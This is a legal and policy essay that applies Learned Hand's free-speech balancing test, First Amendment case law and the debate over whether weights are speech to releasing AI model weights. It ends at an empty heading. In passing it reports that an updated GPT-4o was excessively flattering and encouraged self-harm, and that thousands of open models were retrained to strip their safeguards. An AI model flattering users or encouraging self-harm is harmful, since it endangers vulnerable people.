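# Learned Hand's test of gravity discounted by improbability, applied to releasing AI model weights and capability details

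## Hand's test and what releasing a model means

Learned Hand's test is a rule from American free-speech law for deciding when a government may restrict speech because of the harm it might cause. Hand, a judge on the federal appeals court in New York, set it out in August 1950 in *United States v. Dennis et al*, which upheld the convictions of the leaders of the American Communist Party. He wrote that courts must ask in each case whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability," justifies a restriction, which may go no further than is "necessary to avoid the danger." A terrible harm can therefore justify a restriction even if it is rather unlikely, but little restriction is justified when the harm is minor, even if it is almost certain.

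The same weighing can help someone decide whether to publish a powerful AI model, or an account of something dangerous it can do. Most people who download a model do ordinary things with it. A few might use it to attack computer systems or make a weapon, and whoever decides has to weigh that chance against what everyone else would lose if the model stayed private.

### The Communist Party case

Eugene Dennis and ten other party officials stood trial under the Smith Act, a 1940 federal statute that made it a crime to advocate overthrowing the government by force or to organise a group that did. Prosecutors charged them with conspiring to do both between April 1945 and July 1948, but not with planning any particular attack. The trial lasted nine months and produced a 16,000-page record. In October 1949 the jury convicted all eleven, and the judge sentenced all but one to five years in prison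 and a $10,000 fine.

The existing rule came from Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in 1919 that the government could punish words only if they created a "clear and present danger" of some harm it had a right to prevent. This rule was a poor fit for the party's leaders because the jury found that they meant to strike as soon as a revolt had a chance. That might be years away. Hand reviewed three decades of Supreme Court decisions and concluded that Holmes's phrase had never had a fixed meaning and was shorthand for a comparison between interests. Hand's test made that comparison explicit.

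Earlier judges had talked about how remote a danger was, and Hand deliberately replaced remoteness with improbability. He argued that if two harms are equally likely, it is irrational to tolerate one because it would come later, and that only "an indifference to those who come after us" could explain doing so. Delay still matters because something may check the harm in the meantime, and because harms further in the future are harder to predict. Both reasons apply to a published AI model, which people may go on using and modifying for years.

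The Supreme Court affirmed the convictions in *Dennis v. United States* (1951). Chief Justice Fred Vinson quoted Hand's sentence and added, "We adopt this statement of the rule." Three other justices joined his opinion, two agreed with the result for other reasons, and two dissented, so only a plurality endorsed Hand's wording. In cases about advocacy of law-breaking, the Court has since replaced it with a stricter standard. Hand himself may not have liked it much. According to a University of Baltimore note on *Dennis v. United States*, he privately still preferred the more protective approach he had taken as a trial judge in 1917, and wrote as he did in 1950 because he took his duty to follow the Supreme Court seriously.

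### Gravity, improbability and necessity

Nobody disputed that a violent revolution would be very bad, but Vinson's opinion makes gravity harder to measure. The defendants could say that a Communist uprising in the United States had almost no chance of succeeding. Vinson answered that even a doomed attempt would do enough physical and political damage for Congress to prevent it. His answer shifts the discussion from a successful revolution to an attempted one, which is far more likely and far less grave. Anyone who combines the gravity of the successful revolution with the probability of the attempt will get a danger much larger than either event presents. The same mistake is easy to make with AI, where an attempted biological attack and a successful one differ enormously in both gravity and probability.

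No one in the case put a number on the improbability. The trial judge kept the question from the jury, saying that the sufficiency of the danger was a matter of law "about which you have no concern." The nine-month trial produced plenty of evidence about the party's organisation and discipline, but Hand judged the chance that the conspirators would act mostly from the state of the world in the summer of 1948: Soviet power, strong Communist parties across western Europe, and the Berlin blockade. He thought any border incident might start a war, and he did not see how anyone could ask for a more probable danger. Vinson reasoned in much the same way from "the inflammable nature of world conditions," so the estimate that decided the case rested heavily on the judges' own reading of the news.

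Under the last part of the test, even a grave and likely danger justifies only as much restriction as is needed to avoid it, so a court has to consider whether a milder measure would be enough. Hand asked whether open discussion and publicity might weaken the party before it had a chance to act. He accepted this as a "proper enough antidote in ordinary times" but rejected it for an organisation as disciplined as this one.

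Hand's test has the structure of a multiplication, though it isn't strictly a calculation. Vinson conceded that the standard was "not a neat, mathematical formulary." Steiner (2009), in *Gravity of the Evil Test*, described Hand's reasoning as "almost algebraic" and pointed out that if the feared harm is grave enough, even a small probability could justify suppressing speech. This matters a good deal for AI, because some of the harms people fear from it are about as grave as any harm could be.

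### The barge and the formula

Hand had already written the test as algebra three years before *Dennis*, in a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, lay at a Manhattan pier with several other barges tied outside her. Men from a tug adjusted the mooring lines incorrectly, and the barges broke loose and drifted down the river. A tanker's propeller then knocked a hole in the *Anna C* near her bottom. Two tugs with pumps were close enough to keep her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking. Her attendant, the bargee, had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier.

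Her owner wanted full compensation from the companies responsible for the moorings. Whether it could have it depended on whether the owner had been careless in leaving the barge unattended, and in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947) Hand made that depend on three quantities: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner owes the precaution when

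B < P × L

If a breakaway would cause $100,000 of damage and has a 1 per cent chance of happening, the owner should take any precaution that would prevent it and would cost less than $1,000. These figures are only illustrative, and Hand himself used none. He observed that the danger grows when a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded, but also that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison." He held only that, in a busy wartime harbour, the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. The owner therefore had to bear part of the loss from the sinking.

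Hand's terms also apply to a decision about releasing a model. Gravity (L) is the size of the harm if it happens. The burden (B) is what people lose by restricting or delaying the release. The probability (P) is the *added* probability, or how much the release raises the chance of the harm compared with not releasing. This is because some harm may occur whether or not this particular model comes out.

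The two rules differ in what follows when B is the smaller side. In the barge case, the owner must take the precaution and is liable if it doesn't, while in *Dennis* the government may restrict the speech but doesn't have to. The burden also falls on different people. A barge owner pays for its own attendant, whereas a ban on publishing something burdens everyone who would have read or used it, most of whom threaten nobody.

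### Open weights and access through a server

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training and uses to turn a request into an answer. Kimi K3, a large model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge.

Developers can share a model without handing over a copy of its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out a range of options, starting with models that no outsider can use. The next option is to let people use a model only through an app. Developers can also let other companies' software call the model through an API (a programming interface to the developer's servers), and some APIs let customers adapt the model too. In all these cases, the weights stay on machines the developer controls. Developers of open-weight models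 publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the models. Some also publish their training data and code. This is the proper meaning of "open source", though people often use the term for open weights alone.

Kimi K3 went from a hosted service to a model with published weights within days. Moonshot introduced it on 17 July 2026 on its own servers, and demand was so heavy that the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days later. It had promised to publish the weights by 27 July so that other organisations could host and modify the model, as Krywko reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026). It published them on schedule, along with a technical report and the key infrastructure behind the training, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Before it released the weights,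 Moonshot could have altered K3 for every user or switched it off.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrated the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. Outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights and people were downloading them more than three million times a month. A company that runs its own servers can also check who its customers are, watch for misuse, filter requests and answers, and close accounts. A user with the weights can delete the filters. Training the model to refuse harmful requests is harder to remove, but further training can undo it. Casper and colleagues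 counted thousands of open-weight text models that people had retrained to disable their safeguards.

Websites that host models can take one down, which deters casual users but does not affect the copies people already have. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open release "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. Their view is somewhat more credible because several of them work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own models' weights. For Hand's test, this means that wrongly publishing a model is harder to correct than wrongly holding it back. A developer that wrongly holds a model back loses the benefits of release during the delay but can still publish later, while one that wrongly publishes can only try to limit the damage. This is a reason to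 consider waiting seriously, but it does not settle the matter, because the benefits lost during a delay may also be large.

Anyone can download the largest open models, but Tse and colleagues note that running and retraining them takes substantial computing power and expertise. They therefore expect the risk of deliberate misuse to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and they trail the best closed models by some months. Lambert's October 2026 lecture, *Open Language Models*, lists the key open releases from February to August of that year, all of them from Moonshot or Z.AI. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in early December, 93 days behind the best closed models.

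### Capability details

A developer might hesitate to publish either model weights or capability details. Capability details are published information about how to obtain a dangerous result, such as a research paper, the results of a safety evaluation or a description of an attack. Examples include a paper explaining how to strip a model's safeguards and a test report showing which steps of a weapons project a model can help with.

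A developer can release a model's weights and its capability details separately. It might keep a model on its servers and publish a frank account of the dangers found in testing, or release the weights and say little about how it made or tested them. Casper and colleagues argue that openness about research, methods and evaluations, as well as weights, is essential to learning how to manage the risks of open models. They complain, for example, that developers often don't report how much harmful material they filtered from the training data, which makes it hard to find out whether filtering works. Published details are as hard to take back as weights, but a reader has to understand and act on them to cause harm, while a model performs some of the task itself.

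### Who applies the test

A developer deciding whether to publish has more freedom than anyone else who might use Hand's test, because the First Amendment binds only government. A company may keep its weights private for any reason, with or without evidence. For a developer, the test is a way of thinking clearly, and the barge version fits better than the *Dennis* version because the question is whether the company owes other people the precaution of holding back. But the company's own interests mostly favor publishing, while most of any harm from misuse would fall on strangers. Krywko suggests, for example, that publishing K3's weights could help Moonshot compete with American companies by spreading the model far beyond its own computers.

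A government deciding whether to forbid publication is in the position Hand had in mind, because it would be overriding someone else's wish to publish. In the United States, the First Amendment then applies to whatever part of the publication counts as speech. But American law has limited reach when the strongest open weights come from Beijing. The First Amendment doesn't bind China's government, and analysts quoted by Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, thought that government might soon change its own rules as Chinese models approached the frontier. Weights also cross borders as easily as any other file, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists managing their risks as an area of mutual interest between countries.

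A court may later review either decision. If a government bans a release, the developer can sue, and the judge must decide whether the Constitution allows the ban. If a developer publishes and someone gets hurt, the victim can sue for negligence, and the judge may well apply the barge formula. Hand wrote that how likely the speech is to bring about the harm is a question of fact. Whether that danger outweighs the harm of repressing the speech is "not a question of fact at all," because it requires a choice between conflicting interests, which ordinarily belongs to a legislature. He made that choice himself in *Dennis* only because he thought that Congress could not have drafted a rule for every occasion and had left the job to the courts.

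## What courts have done with the test since 1951

The Supreme Court has never overruled *Dennis*, but since 1969 it has not used Hand's test to decide when a state may punish someone for advocating crime. Hand's words still appear in a narrower set of cases, mostly about what newspapers may print. In those cases the Court has asked for far better proof of danger than Hand had in 1950, and the newspapers won the leading ones.

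### The other opinions in *Dennis*

Two justices voted to uphold the convictions without joining Vinson's opinion, and both doubted that judges could do the weighing Hand described. Felix Frankfurter favoured comparing the interests openly, but he wrote in his concurrence that they are "not subject to quantitative ascertainment," so it matters greatly who compares them. He left that to Congress and would have overturned its choice only if it had no reasonable basis. He also acknowledged that convicting the party's leaders would add to the risks faced by loyal citizens who wanted some of the same reforms, and he thought it self-delusion to pretend otherwise.

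Justice Robert Jackson objected that, to measure the danger from a nationwide conspiracy, a judge would have to predict how well its propaganda would work, when its leaders would think it was time to act and how fast the existing government might decay. He called this "a prophecy" in "the guise of a legal decision" and expected the answers to reflect the judges' own politics. He would have kept Holmes's "clear and present danger" test for small matters, such as a hot-headed speech on a street corner, and convicted the Communist Party's leaders under the ordinary law of conspiracy. His objection applies with some force to a published model, because the forecast has to cover what strangers will do with it over several years.

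Hugo Black, dissenting, pointed out that prosecutors had charged the defendants only with agreeing to talk and publish later, not with attempting a revolution or even with saying or writing anything. He considered the charge a form of advance censorship, and hoped that "in calmer times" a later Court would restore the lost protection for speech.

The other dissenter, William Douglas, focused on the evidence. The defendants had taught mainly from four Communist books that any library could lawfully keep. If they had been teaching sabotage, bomb-planting or street warfare, he wrote, he would have had "no doubts" about punishing them. So although Douglas thought the convictions were outrageous, he still treated instruction in dangerous methods differently from political argument. Some capability details are much closer to that kind of instruction than to political argument.

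### How likely the overthrow was

The opinions in *Dennis* contain some evidence about how likely a Communist revolution in the United States really was. Frankfurter cited a report that the party had at least 60,000 members in 1947, or roughly one American in 2,400. He conceded that no reliable data traced any sabotage or espionage directly to the defendants. He quoted the diplomat George Kennan, who described the party as a tiny minority with no real contact with the feelings of most Americans. Douglas doubted that the Communists could carry a single village in an election, and expected the FBI to pick up their followers overnight if war came. According to the encyclopedia entry *Dennis v. United States 341 U.S. 494 (1951)*, the government had presented no evidence that the defendants' activities created a present danger of revolution.

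Some of the most alarming evidence concerned espionage, which the defendants weren't on trial for. Frankfurter relied on a Canadian inquiry into a Soviet spy ring and on the case of Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Both were good reasons to think that some Communists would spy. Espionage was a real danger and much more likely than revolution, but its probability is a poor guide to the probability of an uprising.

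In the case that gave the test its authority, able judges seem to have seriously overestimated the danger, even after a nine-month trial. Very little in the record supports Hand's high estimate. No uprising came, though that alone doesn't prove the judges wrong, because most unlikely disasters never happen and the prosecutions may have weakened the party.

### The approach Hand preferred

An earlier opinion of Hand's would have spared judges this kind of guess. In the summer of 1917, New York's postmaster refused to mail an issue of *The Masses*, a self-described revolutionary magazine, because he thought its attacks on the war tended to cause insubordination and obstruct recruiting (Weinstein 2018, *Learned Hand's Masses Decision*). Hand, then a trial judge, ordered him to accept it. Hand read the Espionage Act as letting the government act against critics only if they told readers that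 it was their duty or in their interest to break the law.

A judge applying this rule has to interpret the words but doesn't have to predict their consequences. Blasi (2018), in *Learned Hand's Seven Other Ideas about the Freedom of Speech*, explains that a speaker who chooses words carefully can therefore cause serious harm on purpose and escape punishment, while a test of predicted consequences gives judges and juries more room to punish unpopular people who are probably harmless. In a letter to the free-speech scholar Zechariah Chafee, Hand admitted that the state would lose almost nothing of value by suppressing people who meant to cause law-breaking but avoided urging it. He still preferred the stricter rule because he expected officials to abuse a looser one.

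An appeals court reversed *Masses*, but the opinion later became influential. The Supreme Court affirmed *Dennis*, which FIRE's *Masses Publishing Co. v. Patten* describes as criticised and relatively overlooked. The evidence that Hand still privately preferred *Masses* in 1950 is second-hand. The University of Baltimore note takes it from a casebook, which cites his biographer Gerald Gunther. But it fits the letters, and it suggests that Hand had reservations about letting officials use a test like his own.

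The *Masses* rule is hard to apply to a model release because a file of weights or a laboratory report doesn't urge anyone to do anything. (Whether weights count as speech is a separate question.) People who worry about a release are worried about its consequences, which they have to predict.

### From *Yates* to *Brandenburg*

The Court began to narrow *Dennis* in *Yates v. United States* (1957). A jury had convicted fourteen Communist leaders in California under the same Smith Act. Justice John Marshall Harlan read the Act as covering advocacy of action but not the teaching of revolution as an abstract doctrine. Speakers had to urge their listeners to do something, even if only in the future, and not merely to believe in something. The Court ordered acquittals for five defendants and allowed new trials for the other nine, but prosecutors dropped those cases because they lacked the evidence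 Harlan's reading required.

Harlan was interpreting a statute, so he did not formally change Hand's test, and he did not require that the action urged be imminent. But he made prosecutors prove what each defendant had actually urged, and they could no longer use world conditions to make up for missing proof.

The larger change came in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, had invited a television reporter to film a rally on an Ohio farm, where he spoke of possible "revengeance" against the government. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence for political ends and sentenced him to one to ten years. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction and set an imminence requirement. As Strasser quotes the rule, a state may punish advocacy of law-breaking only if it is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. The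 justices didn't admit to abandoning *Dennis*. A footnote in their unsigned opinion treats it as consistent with the new rule, which is hard to believe because the *Dennis* defendants were waiting for circumstances to permit a revolt.

*Hess v. Indiana* (1973) removed most of the remaining doubt. During an antiwar protest, a man shouted that the crowd would take the street "later," or possibly "again." The Court held that this was at worst advocacy of illegal action "at some indefinite future time," which a state could not punish.

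Under the *Brandenburg* rule, the gravity of the crime doesn't matter. Someone who urges a crowd to smash windows and someone who urges it to poison a reservoir have the same protection until the crime is both imminent and likely. The rule also restores the element of time, which Hand had removed. In 1927, Justice Louis Brandeis had given the best reason for considering time, in a passage that Douglas quoted at length in *Dennis*. Brandeis wrote that if people have time to expose a bad idea through discussion, "the remedy to be applied is more speech, not enforced silence."

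This reason is weaker for technical information. An argument for revolution loses its force once enough people see its flaws, but a toxin recipe still works however many people denounce it. Defenders can still use the time to repair software or stockpile vaccines, though how much that helps depends on the harm.

### The Pentagon Papers and the Nebraska gag order

*Brandenburg* concerned punishing speech after it occurred. The Court has been even less willing to allow prior restraints, which are orders or licence requirements that stop publication in advance. In June 1971 the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and the government asked the courts to stop them. The Supreme Court refused by six votes to three. Its unsigned opinion did not use any version of Hand's test, but held that there is a heavy presumption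 against any prior restraint and that the government had not overcome it.

The separate opinions show how much proof some justices wanted. Potter Stewart could not say that disclosure would "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country. Byron White joined him, although he was confident that publication would do substantial damage to public interests. White therefore did not think probable and substantial harm was enough for an injunction, but he thought the government might be able to prosecute the newspapers afterwards.

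William Brennan allowed for one peacetime exception, for information that would set off a nuclear holocaust. Even then, he required proof that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause such a disaster. Hand's test would let the government act on a small probability of nuclear war because the harm is so grave, but Brennan required near certainty as well. Lower courts have not always been so strict. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb.

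Chief Justice Warren Burger quoted Hand's test word for word in *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976). After six members of a family were murdered in Sutherland, Nebraska, a town of about 850 people, a judge worried that news coverage would make a fair trial impossible. The judge ordered the press not to report the suspect's confessions or other facts that strongly implicated him until a jury was chosen. Burger began the central part of his opinion with Hand's sentence and then worked through it in some detail (FindLaw).

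Burger readily accepted that an unfair trial would be a grave harm, and he agreed that publicity would be intense and might affect jurors. But he called the trial judge's conclusion about its effect on them "speculative," because it dealt with "factors unknown and unknowable," and he noted that widespread publicity had not prevented fair trials in other cases. He concluded that the probability "was not demonstrated with the degree of certainty our cases on prior restraint require."

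He then considered whether the restriction was necessary. The trial judge had not found that milder measures, such as limits on what lawyers and police could tell reporters, would fail. It was also unclear whether the order would work. A Nebraska court had limited power over publishers elsewhere, and in such a small town rumours would spread anyway and might be worse than accurate reporting. Much of the information had also come out at a public hearing. Justice Lewis Powell, who joined the opinion, added his own condition that no court should issue a restraint if earlier publicity, or publicity from people outside the order, would make it useless. This condition closely resembles the idea of marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what existing models and other sources already make possible. Stopping one developer achieves little if another already offers an equivalent model.

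Nebraska's lawyers could argue that the order only delayed publication. Burger replied that responsible editors often delay stories to check them, but that delays imposed by government are "a different matter." The same distinction separates a developer that holds a model back for testing from an official who orders the delay.

*Nebraska Press* is the strongest modern authority for Hand's test. Five justices adopted his wording, up from four in *Dennis*. All nine agreed that the gag order was unconstitutional, but three of them wanted a complete ban on such orders rather than a balancing test.

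Two years later, in *Landmark Communications v. Virginia* (1978), the Court applied similar reasoning to punishment after publication. A newspaper had accurately reported that a state commission was investigating a judge, and Virginia had fined it $500 for breaching the commission's confidentiality. The state's highest court upheld the fine, partly because the legislature had decided that such disclosures were dangerous. The Supreme Court reversed in an opinion by Burger. He doubted that the clear-and-present-danger test was relevant, but wrote that a court using it must judge for itself how imminent and how large the danger is. The court must then weigh the character and likelihood of the harm against the need for free expression, and consider whether other measures would work. He noted that more than forty other states had similar commissions and managed without criminal penalties. The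 opinion rejected Frankfurter's deference to legislatures, at least where a statute punishes accurate reporting about public affairs.

### What remains of the test

| Kind of case | What the government must show | What remains of Hand's test |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing advocacy of law-breaking | The speaker aimed at imminent lawless action and was likely to produce it (*Brandenburg*) | Likelihood, as a separate requirement, with no weighing against gravity |
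| Stopping news reports before a criminal trial | A grave and well-proved danger, no adequate milder measure, and an order that would work (*Nebraska Press*) | Hand's full wording, with a demanding standard of proof for probability |
| Punishing accurate reports about judicial bodies | A danger large, likely and imminent enough to outweigh the value of the speech (*Landmark*) | Most of the weighing, although Burger doubted that it belonged there |
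| Stopping publication on national-security grounds | Enough to overcome a heavy presumption, which for key justices meant near certainty of direct and immediate harm (Pentagon Papers) | Gravity still counts, but doesn't make up for a low probability |

A government lawyer can therefore still quote Hand when asking a court to restrict publication, but can't use the gravity of a harm to make up for weak evidence that it is probable. None of these decisions involved software that performs a dangerous task, so a judge in a case about such software would have to reason from them by analogy.

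### Masur's probability threshold

Masur (2007) explains this pattern in *Probability Thresholds*. He argues that scholars and lower courts have traditionally used straightforward cost-benefit analysis when speech conflicts with national security, much as Hand did, but that the Supreme Court has instead used a *probability threshold*, weighing a feared harm, however grave, only if its likelihood exceeds a minimum.

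The difference shows up in a small calculation. Suppose that releasing a model would raise the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, and that restricting it would cost the public $200 million in lost benefits. Suppose also that a court ignores any danger less likely than 1 in 10. All of these figures are illustrative. The expected harm is

P × L = 1/10,000 × $10 trillion = $1 billion

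The harm discounted by its probability is five times the burden, so someone applying Hand's test would restrict the release. A court applying the threshold would allow the release without considering the $10 trillion harm, because the probability is far below 1 in 10.

The threshold seems reckless here, but Masur defends it as a correction for bad estimates. He argues that two things push estimates upwards: the government, which wants to censor, has better information than its opponents, and judges and other lay people tend to overestimate vivid but very unlikely dangers. If the true probability in the example is 1 in 100,000, the expected harm falls to $100 million and Hand's test favours release. The threshold gives the same answer at either probability, so it doesn't require a frightened judge listening to a confident official to choose between them, when nobody has seen enough catastrophes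 to tell them apart by experience and the judge could easily choose the wrong one.

History gives Masur some support. Erwin Griswold, who argued the Pentagon Papers case for the government, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the publication. The newspapers could not have proved this in 1971, because the government held most of the relevant secrets. On the tendency to overestimate, Stone describes a "long and checkered history" in the United States of fear overriding constitutional values when national security seems to be at stake. *Dennis*, decided during the Korean War, belongs to that history.

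If the estimate of 1 in 10,000 was right, the threshold still allows a release that costs society $800 million more than it is worth on average, and almost all of that loss would come in the one disastrous case. The Court has never said how high its threshold is. In *And Yet It Moves*, Collins found surprisingly few court decisions or works on the First Amendment that explore how free speech relates to certainty.

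### Whether the imminence requirement is worth its price

American regulators must generally show that the benefits of a rule justify its costs, but the same showing isn't enough to let an official suppress political speech. Sunstein (2016), in *Does the Clear and Present Danger Test Survive Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, asks why free-speech law is different. He argues that the difficulty of quantifying the costs and benefits of speech doesn't explain the difference, because people can still compare them roughly. He takes the risk of biased officials more seriously, but thinks institutional safeguards could reduce the bias. He thinks the best defence of the imminence requirement is that the speech it protects has not turned out to do much harm, so the requirement passes a cost-benefit test.

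Sunstein and Masur disagree mainly about whether better institutions could fix the estimates. *Dennis* is a bad sign for Sunstein's safeguards, because three courts considered the case, with skilled lawyers on both sides, and nobody produced a usable probability. A modern agency with technical staff might do better than judges relying on news reports, but it would probably still have to use classified evidence that outsiders couldn't check.

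Sunstein's defence of the requirement depends on its record, which he thinks was good from 1960 to 2001. In 2016 he added that the record might still be good, despite doubts about terrorist recruitment. The later *Cornell Law Review* version leaves out this reassurance and extends the doubts to some kinds of "fake news." For very rare harms, even a perfect record is weak evidence. If a catastrophe had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year (again an illustrative figure), there would still be about a 96 per cent chance of 41 years without one. The record also mostly covers speech that had to persuade somebody before it could do damage, whereas a model can do part of the harmful work itself.

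Schauer, in *Is it Better to Be Safe than Sorry?*, compares free speech with the precautionary principle, which calls for guarding against a serious harm before there is proof that it will happen. *Brandenburg* and *Nebraska Press* take the opposite approach by requiring whoever wants to restrict speech to prove the danger first. Schauer argues that many free-speech disputes are about causation. With bomb-making instructions, for example, the issue is whether publication increases the chance that someone will build a bomb. That increase is the added probability (P) in Hand's test, and it can exist even if nobody can trace a particular bombing to a particular page.

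He also separates the effect of one publication from the effect of a whole class of them, which exposes a weakness in any threshold. If each of a hundred releases independently adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, together they add about 1 in 100, but a court that considered them one at a time would never notice the total. A legislature could consider the whole class, though it would need evidence that each release adds to what earlier ones have made possible.

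Masur's reasons apply less well to a developer deciding whether to publish its own model. The developer usually knows more about the model than the government does, although officials may know more about who is planning an attack. The developer also usually gains from publishing, so it is more likely to underestimate the danger than to exaggerate it. A probability threshold protects speakers when a censor exaggerates the danger, but a developer that applied one to its own decisions could use it to dismiss grave risks it already had an incentive to ignore.

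## The legal standard for restricting model weights

No American court appears to have decided whether model weights are speech under the First Amendment, so a judge reviewing a ban on publishing them would have to start from older cases about software. If weights aren't speech, the government would need little more than a sensible reason for the ban. If they are, a rule aimed at what weights can do, such as their dangerous capabilities, would probably face *intermediate scrutiny*, a moderately demanding standard that keeps parts of Hand's test. A rule aimed at the ideas weights express would face the much harsher *strict scrutiny*. A rule that required developers to get a licence before publishing would also have to meet procedural requirements.

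### The software cases

In the 1990s, American export rules restricted encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish a paper about Snuffle, an encryption method he had devised, along with its source code, the version of a program that people write and read. The State Department refused permission for both. Rozenshtein (2024) recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that a district court ruled for Bernstein and even suggested that the First Amendment protects object code, the 1s and 0s that a computer runs. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for him but dealt only with source code, which cryptographers use to explain ideas to one another much as mathematicians use equations. It rejected the government's argument that a program loses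 all protection because it also makes a computer do something.

That opinion has no legal force because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then settled and let Bernstein publish. Other courts adopted the reasoning anyway. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another challenge to the encryption rules, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code as a means of exchanging ideas about programming. It sent the case back to the trial court without striking down the rules, and noted that the government must show that the harms it fears are "real, not merely conjectural," and that its restriction would reduce them.

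*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed with the defendant, a publisher, that the First Amendment applied to the code. But it upheld an order against distributing the code, because the order targeted what the program did and restricted expression only incidentally.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, describes his case as a landmark establishing that code is speech. Rozenshtein thinks it established only that something can be speech even though it is code. His reading fits *Corley* better, and it leaves a judge free to decide that some code isn't speech.

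The reasoning closest to Hand's came in 2016, when the Fifth Circuit refused to let the company Defense Distributed post files for 3D-printed firearms while it challenged the export rules that forbade them. The majority compared the harm from each possible mistake without deciding whether the files were protected speech. If the company stayed offline and later won, it would have lost its rights temporarily, but if it posted the files and later lost, the files would stay available permanently. A judge facing an emergency request to allow or stop a release of weights would probably make the same comparison, since nobody can recall published weights either.

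### Whether weights are speech

Rozenshtein's main argument against protection is that people don't use weights to communicate with each other. He prints the source code of a toy model beside its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer would get nothing from reading the weights, which are useful mainly because a computer can run them.

A developer could reply that weights communicate something, because other researchers learn how a model works by examining them. Rozenshtein answers with an example from Orin Kerr, a law professor who criticised *Junger*. Kerr's point is that handing someone a new padlock to take apart may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. If it did, everything in the world would count as speech about itself.

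Later in 2024 he extended the argument with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They point out that no human writes or can read a model's weights. The Supreme Court treats conduct as expressive when someone means to convey a particular message and the audience is likely to understand it. The three argue that weights meet neither condition. Mark and Scher also conclude, in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

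In a 2024 joint comment to the Commerce Department led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, many civil-liberties groups and academics warned that courts might find that export controls on publishing weights "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue." The comment's weakness is that it relied on the source-code cases, which depended on the fact that people read source code.

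Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, makes a better argument that doesn't depend on weights being code. He divides an AI system into algorithms, which are instructions, and weights, which are data. In a language model, the weights are a statistical picture of a large body of human writing. The developer chose that writing and decided how much each part should count. These choices affect what the model says, so a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC. The Supreme Court has long protected editors who select and arrange other people's words, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) a majority extended the principle to social media companies that do this with algorithms at large scale. Paradis sees no reason for that protection to end when the editor's output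 is a model.

He doesn't think weights should be denied protection just because nobody can read them directly. Nobody can read the pits on a compact disc either, and courts protect instrumental music even though it has no literal meaning.

The compact disc is a weak comparison. A CD player reproduces a song that someone recorded, whereas a language model produces text that no one wrote and that its developer may never have imagined. Paradis acknowledges this difference but doubts that it matters under existing law. His split between algorithms and data is a bigger problem. Two models can run on identical software, yet one can be harmless while the other helps plan an attack on a power grid, solely because their weights differ. The weights therefore determine much of what he attributes to the algorithms. He accepts that governments have more freedom to restrict instructions that only tell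 someone how to do something, and it is hard to see why that freedom should not extend to weights, which store the dangerous ability.

His argument about editing is much stronger against some laws than others. If Congress banned models trained on Marxist books, it would be punishing an editorial choice, and the ban should fail even if people can't read the resulting file. A limit on models that can design a toxin would leave developers free to make nearly all of their editorial choices.

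Salib takes a position in between, arguing that what an AI system writes isn't anyone's protected speech, but that the First Amendment gives weaker protection to the tools and activities that help people speak and listen, such as loudspeakers. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, would protect AI outputs fully, partly because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. The Supreme Court recognised such a right in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), when it stopped the post office from holding back Communist literature from abroad until the addressee asked for it. An American who wanted to download Chinese weights could argue from that case. Rozenshtein accepts that cutting people off from AI models might violate their rights as users, just as a ban on selling a video game would, but notes that most people use models on a company's servers and don't need the weights.

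Rozenshtein and his co-authors have the better case on whether weights are themselves expression. But the tool argument is hard to dismiss, and a cautious judge might well assume that weights have some protection and then consider the rule itself.

If a judge found no protected interest, the government would only have to show a rational connection between its rule and a legitimate purpose. The court would not apply anything like Hand's test, and Congress could ban open weights because of a risk that nobody had measured. A federal agency would still have to stay within its statutory authority and give reasons for its actions.

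### Rules aimed at what weights do

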